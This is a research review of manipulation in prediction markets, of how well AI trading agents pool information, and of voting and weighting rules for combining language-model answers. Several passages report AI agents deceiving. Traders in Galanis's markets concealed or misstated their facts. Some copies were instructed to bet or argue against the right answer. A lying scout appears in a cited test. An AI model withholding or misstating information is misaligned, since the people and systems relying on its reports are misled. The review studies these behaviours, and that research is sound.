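A rich trader can have a larger effect, even if the other traders know the truth. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated 100 well-informed traders and one large trader who always overestimated the event's probability. They also derived a formula for the price error once trading settles down:

$$\text{price error}=\rho\,(W-\eta)$$

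Here $\rho$ is the large trader's share of all the money, $W$ is the probability the large trader acts on, and $\eta$ is the true probability. The formula weights traders by wealth, as Kelly betting does. A trader with 40% of the money who overestimates the probability by 10 points raises the price by 4 points. In the simulations, the large trader needed about 40% of the money to cause a meaningful error. Under the formula, a trader would need 80% of the money to hold a price at 0.9 when the true probability is 0.5, even when acting as if the event were certain.

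The formula assumes that the large trader's share of the money stays fixed, even if the trader loses money. Smart and colleagues also simulated herding, in which the other traders moved their own beliefs toward the market price. Small or moderate herding had little effect on how quickly the price recovered. When traders relied on the price alone, the price recovered more slowly and could swing back and forth.

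Large bets on the 2024 US presidential election show how hard it is to tell knowledge from manipulation. Smart and colleagues mention a French trader's \$45 million bet on Donald Trump on Polymarket, which temporarily raised the price of a Trump win. Rasooly and Rozzi's examples of public concern about manipulation include a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* headline about a "mystery" \$30 million wave of bets on Trump. A trader with good evidence that the polls underestimated Trump would have bought the same contracts as one who wanted to make him look like the likely winner. Trump's victory doesn't show which motive was behind the bets, because a manipulator's preferred candidate can also win.

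How quickly someone trades may help show whether they are informed or manipulating the price. When Kyle extended the model to many rounds of trading, the informed trader spread purchases over time, because buying quickly would have raised the price too soon. The TradeSports attacker sold so fast that the price collapsed, which is a poor way to make money. But an informed trader may rush to act before news becomes public, and a manipulator may buy slowly to look informed. Knowledge Problem's *Deep-pocketed Manipulators Are a Prediction Market's Friend*, a blog post that largely agrees with Hanson and Oprea, says the possibility of manipulation puts "an implied asterisk" next to every price.

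### Changing the outcome itself

If a trader can influence the outcome, manipulation can become profitable. Someone who bets against "the shipment arrives by Friday" and then delays the shipment can win the bet without misleading other traders.

Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found signs that traders manipulated the outcome of Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts. These paid \$1 if Bitcoin's price was higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. A trader could buy a contract, then trade Bitcoin in the last few seconds to push its price above the starting level.

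After the contracts launched in February 2026, the imbalance between buy and sell orders on the Bitcoin exchange Binance grew by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. The increase was largest in windows where the outcome was close enough for a small push to change it. In those windows, about a quarter of the final price move reversed within the next ten seconds. This is good evidence of manipulation, because a price that moved on real news should usually stay at its new level.

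Dai and colleagues examined the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading. When late orders in these windows went against a side that the market had given at least a 90% chance, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. Some of these upsets may have been genuine, because real news can cause a burst of trading. The researchers identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators, based on their profits. Over two months, these accounts made \$8.2 million in the suspicious windows, where ordinary traders lost \$7.6 million, and broke even in the rest.

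Changing how the contract measured Bitcoin's price largely solved the problem. In August 2026, Polymarket replaced the price at a single moment with an average, which from August 14 covered the last 60 seconds. A push during the last ten seconds then had only a sixth of its earlier effect on the outcome, and the unusual trading mostly disappeared. Dai and colleagues identified 921 accounts as manipulators in the 79 days before the change. Those accounts made \$7.4 million in suspicious windows during that time, but only \$8,000 in an equally long period afterward. Accounts chosen for their high profits would probably have earned less later anyway, but such a large drop, together with the change in trading, suggests that the new rule worked.

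### What a debate among models lacks

A stubborn trader who is wrong loses money, but a typical multi-agent debate has no built-in penalty for a model that refuses to revise its answer. If the debate keeps no track records, the model also starts the next question with as much influence as before.

Debaters also usually receive no reward for correcting a mistake, whereas in the LMSR example, undoing the push was worth \$51 to anyone who knew the truth. Mansuri and colleagues found that some models publicly give the majority's answer even when they disagree with it. Training before the debate can reward correct answers, as Liu and colleagues did with self-debate, but a model's operator would have to add that training.

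Debating models can discount a known bias, but the usual debate procedure doesn't ensure that they do. The market maker in Kyle's model can subtract a trader's push on the price only because it knows the push's average size. Debating models often don't know which agent has a reason to mislead them, and the discount that Fukushima measured depended only on the number of messages. Stronger models may do better, since Mythos 5 remained fairly accurate in Anthropic's test with a lying scout. Telling models about an agent's incentives might also help, if they discount its unsupported claims and still check its evidence.

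## How well do markets of AI agents pool what the agents know?

When a trader with private information buys a contract, the price rises, and the other traders can try to work out what the buyer knows. If they succeed, the final price can reflect more than any one trader knew. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) tested whether language models can do this.

In each market, three AI traders bet on whether a company's profits would exceed 1 million. The answer depended on sales in countries A, B and C, which were each equally likely to be high ("yes") or low ("no"). Every trader knew the rule linking sales to the answer and some of the facts about sales, and together the traders always knew enough to determine the answer. Each started with £1,000, and they took turns trading with an LMSR market maker, with one, two or three turns apiece.

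### When theory predicts full pooling

Trading can't always reveal what each trader knows, even when the traders reason perfectly. Suppose two traders each see a different fair coin toss, and a contract pays out if the tosses match. Whatever a trader sees, the chance of a match is 0.5. Neither trader has a reason to move the price away from 0.5, so neither learns anything from the other.

A contract is separable if traders can't get stuck in this way, whatever beliefs they start with. As long as the contract's value is uncertain, there is some possible situation in which a trader's private information gives it a reason to move the price. Ostrovsky (2012) proved that fully rational traders will eventually bring the price of a separable contract to its true value, from any starting price. Galanis used only separable contracts, so the choice of contract can't explain any failure by the traders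 to pool their facts. The theorem assumes unlimited trading, but in these markets one correct trade by each trader is enough.

### An easy structure and a very hard one

In the easy structure, each trader knows about one country, and the contract pays if at least two of the three countries are a yes. In this example, all three are. Trader 1 knows that country A is a yes and that there is a 75% chance of at least one more, so it moves the price to 0.75. Trader 2 can tell that A is a yes, because otherwise Trader 1 would have moved the price to 0.25. Trader 2 knows that its own country is also a yes, which makes two, so Trader 2 moves the price to 1.

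In the very hard structure, each trader knows about the two countries that the easy version would hide from it, and the contract pays only if exactly two are a yes. All three are again a yes, so the contract pays nothing. Perfect traders would reason as follows:

1. Trader 1 knows that B and C are both a yes. The contract pays only if A is a no, so Trader 1 sets the price at 0.5. If B and C had both been a no, it would have set the price at 0, so everyone now knows that at least one of them is a yes.
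2. Trader 2 knows that A and C are both a yes but doesn't know about B, so it leaves the price at 0.5.
3. Trader 3 knows that A and B are both a yes and needs to find out about C. If C were a no, Trader 2 would have worked out from Trader 1's price that B was a yes. That would make exactly two, and Trader 2 would have raised the price to 1. It didn't, so C must be a yes, and Trader 3 moves the price to 0.

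The decisive clue in this trading problem is a price that didn't change. The problem is a version of a well-known logic puzzle about people who can see everyone's face but their own. The models could describe the puzzle when Galanis asked about it separately, but none seemed to recognize it while trading.

| Structure | Contract pays if | Truth for A, B, C | Ideal prices after each trade | Median final price of the right answer |
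|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two are yes | yes, yes, yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | near 1 |
| Medium | all three are yes | yes, yes, no | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | near 1 |
| Hard | all three are yes | yes, yes, yes | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.73 |
| Very hard | exactly two are yes | yes, yes, yes | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.50 |

These medians come from 1,772 markets in January 2026. The traders were eight models, mostly small or inexpensive ones such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, in teams that used either a single model or a mix.

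Some markets failed very badly, which the medians don't show. Across all four structures, the average squared error was 0.266, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a price fixed at 0.5 would have produced. In the very hard structure, over 19% of markets ended at a price that made the wrong answer look almost certain. Traders lost £46 each on average, whereas full pooling would have earned them £25 each.

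People might not do much better. Galanis cites laboratory studies in which most people managed no more than about two steps of reasoning about what others were thinking, but didn't test people in the same markets.

### Comments, more time and feedback

Prices were no more accurate when the traders could post public comments, had more turns, or were told to plan for later rounds. Unlike perfectly rational traders, these traders needed the help, and three honest comments would have been enough to answer any of the questions.

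The traders often withheld their facts. Their private notes averaged 84 words, while their public comments averaged 40. The traders also concealed or misstated their facts more often in the three harder structures than in the easy one. A market gives traders a reason to hide information while they can still trade on it.

A trader loses nothing by being honest on its last turn, but Traders 1 and 2 were barely more open on their last turns. They were more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the three possible lengths of a market, even when they knew that their market would last nine rounds. The models seem to have responded to the numbers 3, 6 and 9 without working out how many turns they had left.

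Galanis then ran 1,728 more markets in which the prompt summarized the earlier findings. Prices became no more accurate, and the traders concealed more. This is a limited test of learning from feedback, because the summary covered topics such as which position in the trading order was most profitable, but not how to infer a fact from a price.

The starting price had no clear effect on average. But in the very hard structure, the worst markets ended up further from the truth when they started closer to it. This could be due to chance, because Galanis tested many combinations and the effect on the average error was only marginally significant.

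### Stronger models make fewer confident mistakes

In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The final price was within 0.1 of the truth in 81% of easy markets, 100% of medium ones and 51% of hard ones, compared with 66%, 87% and 44% for the four most capable January teams. In the very hard structure, the stronger models found the truth no more often, but they made fewer confident mistakes.

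| Final price in very hard markets | January, all teams | January, four most capable teams | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.1 of the truth | 18.7% | 22.2% | 16.7% |
| Within 0.1 of 0.5 | 37.6% | 56.2% | 66.0% |
| Within 0.1 of the wrong answer | 30.3% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| Anywhere else | 13.4% | 12.6% | 6.9% |

Galanis sees the prices near 0.5 as a sign that the models couldn't infer one another's facts. The prices could also reflect reasonable doubt about the other traders. Trader 3 can work out the answer only if it trusts that Trader 2 understood Trader 1's price. If Trader 2 might have left the price at 0.5 whatever it knew, Trader 3 learns little about C and should stay near 0.5 too. A researcher could separate the two explanations by replacing Traders 1 and 2 with programs that trade perfectly and telling Trader 3 about the change. Models have improved since April, so newer ones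 may do better.

Models also have trouble in markets that don't involve hidden facts. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated classic experiments in which buyers and sellers post offers and accept one another's, with language models as the traders. Prices moved more slowly than in human markets toward the level that balances supply and demand, or never settled there.

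### Ten copies of one model

Galanis's traders each had facts that another trader lacked. Copies of one model answering the same question have no private facts to pool, so a market can only combine their guesses. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested such a market with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on TruthfulQA questions with two possible answers.

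The copies traded for three rounds per question in an LMSR market with $b=100$. Each started with \$100 and carried its gains and losses across 50 questions. A copy saw the current prices, then stated an answer and its confidence. If its confidence was higher than the price of that answer, a program bet a share of the copy's money equal to the difference. For example, a copy that was 95% confident when the price was 0.50 would bet \$45 of its \$100, raising the price to 0.68.

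The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten counted as about 1.4 independent opinions. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy alone. The market's margin of error was about five points, and other runs with ten honest copies scored 68.0% and 70.4%, so this gap is too small to show that trading reduced accuracy. But trading didn't help much. Adding copies didn't help much either, as markets with 5 to 40 copies scored between 66.0% and 69.6%.

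The study's betting rule is a weakness. The copies nearly always said they were 90% to 100% confident, whatever their accuracy, so the size of their bets revealed little about the strength of their evidence. Better-calibrated traders might have gained more from the market, though they would still have shared many errors.

Giving the copies different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2% with different roles and 70.4% without, a difference well within the margin of error. Across four model families, errors were also less correlated between different models (0.40 on average) than between runs of the same model (0.68).

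### Preference training makes copies more alike

Begin and colleagues trace part of the correlation to direct preference optimization, a training method that takes pairs of answers and adjusts a model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely. Developers usually apply it after training the model to imitate example answers. Some publish the model from both before and after preference training, which lets researchers isolate the effect of that step.

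| Model | Error correlation before | Error correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton model, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

This is good evidence that preference training made copies of these models more alike. The Princeton result is the weakest, because before preference training that model scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and random guesses have uncorrelated errors. The models are also small by current standards, and TruthfulQA's focus on common misconceptions may raise the correlation.

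Begin and colleagues conclude that markets of language models become less diverse as the models become more aligned. Their training comparison supports a narrower claim, that samples from the same model become more alike. As Fortuna and Bertalanič's formula implies, a model that answers each question more consistently has a higher error correlation between its samples. When Begin and colleagues lowered Llama's temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, this correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.85 while accuracy barely changed. Preference training may have raised the correlation in much the same way, by making each model's answers more consistent. To find out whether it also makes different companies' models more alike, researchers could compare the correlation between those models before and after the training.

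More consistent answers can also be more accurate. The larger Tulu model's accuracy rose by ten points with preference training, so anyone using a single copy would prefer that version.

### Misleading agents in a market and a debate

Begin and colleagues compared the market with a debate among the same number of copies. They also told some copies to work out the right answer and then bet or argue against it.

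| Honest and misleading copies | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 67.6% ± 5.2 | 74.0% ± 2.3 |
| 5 and 5 | 59.2% ± 6.7 | 67.3% ± 4.7 |
| 2 and 8 | 58.8% ± 2.7 | 50.0% ± 11.3 |
| 1 and 9 | 59.6% ± 5.7 | 44.0% ± 4.5 |

Debate scored higher than the market when most copies were honest and lower when most were misleading. Only the last row shows a clear difference, because the margins of error overlap in the others. Begin and colleagues ran the market five times and the debate three times. Debate's 74.0% may not beat a single agent, since one agent's first answers scored 76.4% in a separate test.

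The market's 59.6% accuracy is surprisingly high. If nine copies could identify the truth 70% of the time and always bet against it, the market should be right only about 30% of the time. Some copies probably didn't follow the instruction. The misleading copies may also have lost money over the 50 questions, which would give the honest one more influence, as a market is supposed to do. Resetting every copy's budget before each question would show how much these losses affected the result.

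In another version, a program stopped the misleading copies from betting when the price of the right answer was above 0.65. With one honest copy and nine misleading ones, accuracy rose from 58.4% to 75.2%. Begin and colleagues argue that the cost of moving a confident price can deter manipulators. But their program made the copies stop, and its rule depended on which answer was right, so the result doesn't show that a real manipulator would give up.

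### Inference, shared errors and money

The two studies found different problems that need different remedies. Galanis's traders had all the evidence they needed between them, but often failed to infer it from prices. Putting all three facts in one prompt would fix that, since a model would then only have to count the yeses, but using more varied models might not. In the study by Begin and colleagues, each copy had little information that the others lacked, so the copies would have kept their shared errors even if they had inferred everything perfectly from prices.

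Traders' budgets had little effect on Galanis's results. With £1,000 and $b=100$, any trader could move the price from 0.5 to above 0.999, so the final price mostly depended on what the last trader believed. In the market of copies, small budgets limited each trader's influence, and those budgets changed with earlier wins and losses. Neither study gave different starting budgets to traders with the same evidence, which would have directly measured how much influence money buys.

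*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) proposes an alternative in which each agent submits one prediction and one wager, and the wagers determine each prediction's weight. The agents don't have to interpret a moving price, but they can't use one another's trades to revise their predictions.

### AI agents in real prediction markets

The investing app Public now lets customers' AI agents trade event contracts through Kalshi (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*).

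Early results were poor. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, \$10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from January 2026. Each model lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. On Polymarket, where they could choose from all the available markets, they lost only 1.1% on average over four weeks, but one never traded there and another made only 18 trades. Zhang and colleagues also tested four newer models with simulated money, but only for three days, which is too short to show much.

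A model can forecast well and still lose money, because it has to beat the price by more than the cost of trading. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) lists a Kalshi fee of 1.75 cents for immediately buying a contract priced at 50 cents. If the true probability is 0.51, a model that estimates this correctly and buys at that price would still lose an average of 0.75 cents per contract. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, Prophet Arena, in which leading models' probabilities were about as good as the market's but their bets didn't break even.

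Trading too often adds to the losses. Arora and Malpani replayed four Kalshi events and found that GPT-4.1 nano, a small and now old model, lost 2.77% of its money, while a random trader lost 0.13%. The model lost more because it traded 25 times as many contracts. Its loss per contract was slightly smaller, at about 5 cents compared with 6 for the random trader.

Comparisons of forecasts also favor the market price. Douven found that the average forecast of 15 models had about twice the Brier score of a human prediction market. Douven attributes the gap to the human traders' ability to react to one another and to new information, but the models also couldn't search for news. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four models with a bookmaker over 104 matches. The models made similar predictions and couldn't beat the betting market,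 though they differed in how well they managed their bets.

These results show that the models had little profitable information that was missing from the price. They don't show what would happen if AI agents supplied much of the money, since Zhang and colleagues' models traded too little to move prices. If thousands of customers used agents built on the same model, their bets could move a price as much as thousands of independent bets would, while adding little more evidence than a single bet.

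AI traders can also gain influence without forecasting well. Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* describes bots that profit by reacting faster than people and exploiting price differences. Those profits give the bots more money to bet with.

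## Which voting and weighting rules discount copies and loud voices?

In a market, traders gain or lose influence as they win or lose money, but the operator of a vote can set each model's influence directly by choosing its weight. The main rules for choosing weights differ in whether the operator has to know the models' track records, how their errors overlap, or the reasons behind their answers. Each rule removes some kinds of influence and lets in others.

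### Weights from track records

When independent voters choose between two options, the best rule, from Grofman and colleagues, gives each vote a log-odds weight of $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the voter's accuracy. Adding these weights is equivalent to multiplying the odds that each vote contributes.

Suppose three models have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. If the best model says yes and the other two say no, yes wins by 2.20 to 0.81. The odds in favor of yes are $9/(1.5\times1.5)$, or 4 to 1, so yes is the better answer. A plain majority would be right 79% of the time, compared with 90% for the best model alone. The weaker models never change the weighted answer, but their votes affect how confident we should be in it.

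*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule to questions with $K$ options, giving each model a weight of $\log((K-1)p/(1-p))$. Agreement counts for more when there are more options, because independent models are less likely to make the same mistake by chance. To overrule two agreeing models that are each 60% accurate, a third model needs an accuracy above about 69% with two options and about 87% with four.

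Log-odds weights don't depend on a model's status or assertiveness, and a model that only guesses gets a weight of zero. But they don't discount copies. If one of the 60% models answers six times and every answer counts, the answers have a combined weight of 2.43 and overrule the best model. Short track records are also a problem, since a model that got all ten of its test questions right would have an infinite weight. A common fix is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each record, which lowers that weight to 2.40.

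Weighting makes little difference when the models are about equally good. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, weighting each judge by its accuracy raised the panel's accuracy on the main dataset from 72.0% to 72.2%. The judges' individual accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%, so the weights could change the outcome only when the vote was tied, which happened on about 1% of items. This result is weak evidence about how much weighting could help a panel whose judges differ more in accuracy.

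### Rewarding honest probabilities

If models state probabilities, their weights can vary by question. A well-calibrated model that says 95% should get a weight of $\log(0.95/0.05)$, or 2.94, and one that says 60% should get 0.41. But this gives an advantage to models that state high confidence, unless the operator checks whether that confidence is justified.

A proper scoring rule is a way to grade probabilities so that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is one example. If a model believes that an event has probability $p$ but reports $r$, its expected penalty is

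$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2=p(1-p)+(r-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when the report is honest. A model that assigns an event a probability of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21 if it reports 0.7 and 0.30 if it claims certainty. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the model would expect 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for claiming certainty. Weights based on that penalty would therefore reward models for exaggerating.

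The logarithmic score is also proper, and Kelly bettors' shares of the money in a market change in line with it. Either score can determine weights without a market, but the incentive to report honestly works only on forecasters that try to improve their expected score. Language models may not try unless their training rewards it. The operator can still use past scores and outcomes to identify an overconfident model, and if its "90%" answers are right 70% of the time, count them as 70%.

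Giving all the weight to the top scorer can encourage exaggeration again, because a forecaster who is unlikely to win with honest forecasts may gamble on extreme ones. Scoring also doesn't discount copies, since a copy earns the same score as the original.

### One vote per family

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) tested a rule that limits the influence of copies and close relatives. The panel had 17 models from eight families, including five from the Qwen2.5-VL family. All the models answer questions about images.

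The models in each family first hold a log-odds vote among themselves. The families then vote, each with a weight based on the accuracy $P_f$ of its internal vote:

$$W_f=\log\frac{P_f}{1-P_f}$$

The argument for family voting uses the effective number of opinions. On VQAv2, a set of general questions about pictures, errors within a family had an average correlation of 0.67, so five models from one family count as about 1.4 opinions, but an ordinary vote counts them as five. Bugaud argues that family voting does better when errors are more correlated within families than between them, every family is right more than half the time, and the families differ in size. The proof is only a sketch, and the results suggest that these conditions aren't enough. Bugaud finds that all three hold on VQAv2, yet family voting did slightly worse there than an ordinary log-odds vote.

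| Rule | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds vote of all 17 models | 86.70% | 85.87% | 64.02% |
| One vote per family | 86.57% | 85.27% | 64.18% |
| Partial discount for family size | 86.87% | 86.07% | 64.33% |

Family voting helped most on questions where the best model was right but the ordinary vote was wrong. On VQAv2, it got 26% of these right, but they made up only 2.5% of the questions. It also lost 1.5 points on the much larger group of questions that both the best model and the majority had answered correctly, which canceled the gain.

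On TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, the rule reduced the influence of a large family that deserved more than one vote. The three most accurate models all belonged to that family, Qwen2.5-VL. Errors within families were also less correlated on this benchmark, at 0.59, so five models from one family would count as about 1.5 independent models. Reducing the best family's influence probably hurt accuracy more than the influence of weak families, which Bugaud also blames. Log-odds weighting already gives almost no influence to a model like Phi-4, which was right 46% of the time.

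The partial discount in the table divides each model's weight by its family's size raised to the power 0.4, then multiplies the result by the accuracy of the family's best member. With the size discount alone, five equally weighted models from one family count as about 2.6 votes. This rule beat the ordinary vote on all three sets, but only by 0.2 to 0.3 points.

Family names are also an imperfect guide to shared errors. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors all came from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of opinions from 2.18 to 1.93. The loss of two judges explains only part of that drop, since seven judges with the panel's average correlation would count as about 2.1 opinions. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) argues that models rarely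 fall into neat groups, because their training data, architectures and prompts overlap in different ways.

An operator with some trusted answers can measure the overlap instead. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* scores each majority decision by how correlated its supporters' errors are. If every pair of $n$ supporters has the same error correlation $\rho$, the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

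which is the square root of their effective number of opinions. Five supporters with a correlation of 0.1 score higher than eight with a correlation of 0.6. The score doesn't change any decision, but it helps an operator choose which ones to keep.

This discount suits panels in which most judges share errors. When the errors were concentrated in a small group, counting only supporters outside that group worked better. The study therefore used a small set of trusted examples to choose a rule. On eight other datasets about factual accuracy, that procedure led to a plain majority vote every time.

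### Choosing models by what they add

Another way to limit copies is to leave them off the panel. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, choose models by mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $Y$ be the right answer to a true-or-false question, $X_j$ model $j$'s answer and $E_j$ whether it is wrong, with $X_S$ and $E_S$ for the models already on the panel. If errors are equally likely on true and false statements, adding model $j$ gains

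$$I(Y;X_j)-I(X_j;X_S)+I(E_j;E_S)$$

The first term measures the model's accuracy. The second subtracts the overlap between the model's answers and the panel's, and the third adds back the overlap in errors, because a known pattern of errors makes the votes easier to interpret.

Suppose the panel has one model, which is right 80% of the time. Adding an exact copy gives the panel $0.28-1+0.72=0$ bits. Adding an independent model that is right 70% of the time gives it $0.12-0.04+0=0.08$ bits. With only these two models, the gain affects how confident to be but never the answer, since the better model always outweighs the other. With a second independent 70% model, the two weaker models can together outweigh the best one.

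Turkmen and colleagues prove that if errors are independent, the best panel consists of the most accurate models. If errors are correlated, leaving out a strong model can improve the panel. On medical questions, their method picked GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1, then chose Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash over GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini. This panel had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. Choosing models only to avoid overlap worked less well, because it brought in models that were right only about two thirds of the time.

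The method needs many questions with known answers because it interprets each combination of votes by how often the right answer was "true" when the models voted that way before. The number of possible combinations grows from 32 with five models to 8,192 with thirteen. On general knowledge questions, with 8,000 examples to learn from, the error rate rose from 14.1% with six models to 17.1% with all thirteen. Selection also has a drawback that weighting avoids, since a model left off the panel can't affect the result even when it is the only one with the right answer.

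### Answers more popular than expected

The surprisingly popular rule, which Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed in 2017, selects the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted.

The rule works because voters' predictions average over the possible right answers. Suppose everyone knows that 90% of people would say "yes" if "yes" were right, and 70% would say "yes" even if "no" were right. "Yes" wins the vote either way. But the voters don't know which answer is right, so they all predict a "yes" vote between 70% and 90%. If only 70% then say "yes", "no" has received more votes than predicted, so the rule selects it.

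Choosing the answer that gets more votes than voters predicted limits the influence of a popular misconception, but it also lets voters affect the result through their predictions. If several copies of a model vote yes and predict that hardly anyone else will, they can make yes look surprisingly popular. In tests by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, the rule also didn't reliably beat a single sample from a language model.

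Ai and colleagues replace the voters' predictions with agreement rates, which an operator can measure without knowing any right answers. They also propose the opposite rule, Inverse Surprising Popularity. It asks how often each model would be expected to give an answer if the other models had answered differently, then subtracts those expected votes from the real ones. With two options and $N$ models, this is the same as giving model $j$ the weight

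$$w_j=1+\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i\ne j}(2a_{ij}-1)$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the share of questions on which models $i$ and $j$ agree. The weight is therefore twice the model's average agreement with the others. In Ai and colleagues' version of the surprisingly popular rule, the plus sign before the fraction becomes a minus, so the weight is twice the model's average disagreement.

If models make errors independently and do better than guessing, those that agree with the others more often are more accurate. Under these assumptions, Ai and colleagues prove that the right answer's average lead is largest with the inverse rule, smaller with a plain vote, and smallest with the surprisingly popular rule. A larger average lead doesn't guarantee that the right answer wins more often. Without independence, the inverse rule can backfire because copies agree with each other, so the rule gives them extra weight.

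### Accuracy estimated from agreement

Ai and colleagues' other rule, Optimal Weight, uses the log-odds formula. When nobody knows the models' accuracies, it estimates them from agreement rates. For two independent models with accuracies $x_1$ and $x_2$ on two-option questions,

$$2a_{12}-1=(2x_1-1)(2x_2-1)$$

Three models give three such equations, which is enough to solve for all three accuracies. For example, models with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 would agree on 58%, 58% and 52% of questions, and solving the equations with those agreement rates gives the correct accuracies.

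This method can give badly wrong weights when models share errors. Suppose the two weaker models are near-copies that agree on 90% of questions, and everything else stays the same. The equations then estimate their accuracy at 95% and the best model's at 59%, so the pair gets most of the weight because the two models agree with each other.

Ai and colleagues tested both rules on four models from different families, including GPT-4o and Phi-4. The models answered general knowledge questions (MMLU) and predicted which of two responses people prefer (UltraFeedback) and which women would drop out of a maternal health phone program in India (ARMMAN).

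| Questions | Plain vote | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Optimal Weight | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The gains are small but consistent, and they require no answer key. On the two-option questions, the inverse rule's gains probably came from breaking ties, because with four models that agree at least half the time, its weights cannot overturn a 3 to 1 vote.

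Pooling eight models, two from each family, lowered Optimal Weight's score on UltraFeedback to 72.4%. Adding weaker models shouldn't hurt if the weights are optimal, so the estimated weights were probably wrong, perhaps because the models shared errors.

Kohli tested an older method of this kind, which Dawid and Skene developed in 1979 to estimate how often each person makes each kind of mistake. It lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7% on one dataset and raised it from 88.7% to 89.5% on another. Across four datasets, neither this method nor accuracy weighting closed more than 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and a panel of independent judges with the same individual accuracy.

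### Judges that read the reasons

Rules that only count answers can't tell whether a minority has a better argument. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, use a system that looks for the point where the arguments part ways:

1. A program splits each agent's written solution into steps.
2. It merges steps with similar meanings, so the solutions form a tree that branches wherever they diverge.
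3. At each branch, a judge model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each side, then picks the better-supported side.
4. The system follows that side to the next branch and repeats the comparison until it reaches an answer.

If five agents set up a problem the same way but three then use the wrong unit, the judge compares only the steps where their units differ. Five copies of the same step appear as one branch, so repetition doesn't make the argument longer.

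On math and general knowledge questions, this method beat a majority vote by about 3 points on average. When the vote on grade-school math problems was wrong but some agent was right, the method found the right answer 65% of the time, compared with 7% for a judge that read all the solutions in full. When the majority was right, the method kept its answer 97% of the time. The agents were small models, and the gain was only 0.4 to 0.7 points for the strongest of them, which already scored above 92% by voting.

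The judge can reintroduce influence because, as Yang and colleagues note, it may prefer the branch with more supporters even when its evidence is weaker. They trained their judge on pairs of right and wrong branches with varying support, so that it couldn't pick the right one by popularity alone. But the judge's prompt still includes the number of supporters. Hiding that number would be a simpler safeguard, and comparing the judge's choices with and without it would show how much the count affects them.

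Hiding the count doesn't help if the judge shares the panel's mistaken belief. In Kim and colleagues' study, models tended to accept wrong answers that they would have given themselves. A judge also decides every disputed question alone, so its errors matter more than any single voter's. A judge that makes different mistakes from the panel is therefore more useful than a slightly more accurate one that makes the same mistakes.

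### Learning which answers to trust

An operator who has many questions with known answers can train a separate program to choose among the models' answers. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, did this with three small models and about 3,200 questions. The program used the similarity of the answers, each model's stated confidence and past accuracy, and another model's ratings of the reasoning. It was right on 60.3% of new questions, compared with 55.6% for the best single model and 52.2% for a majority vote.

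In a simpler version of the program, removing the information about similarity lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, while removing the ratings of the reasoning lowered it by 2.1. The program therefore still depended heavily on agreement. Mistral-7B, one of the three models on the panel, also produced the ratings, so some of the reasoning it rated was its own. Kallem's examples deserve less weight than the averages because one describes two truthful models as a minority, which is impossible on a panel of three.

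Bugaud's learned scorer uses how many models and model families support each answer, and how accurate those supporters are. It beat the log-odds vote by about 0.7 points on VQAv2, 0.6 on TextVQA and 2.5 on GQA. GQA counts only exact matches as correct, so some of the GQA gain may come from learning the expected wording.

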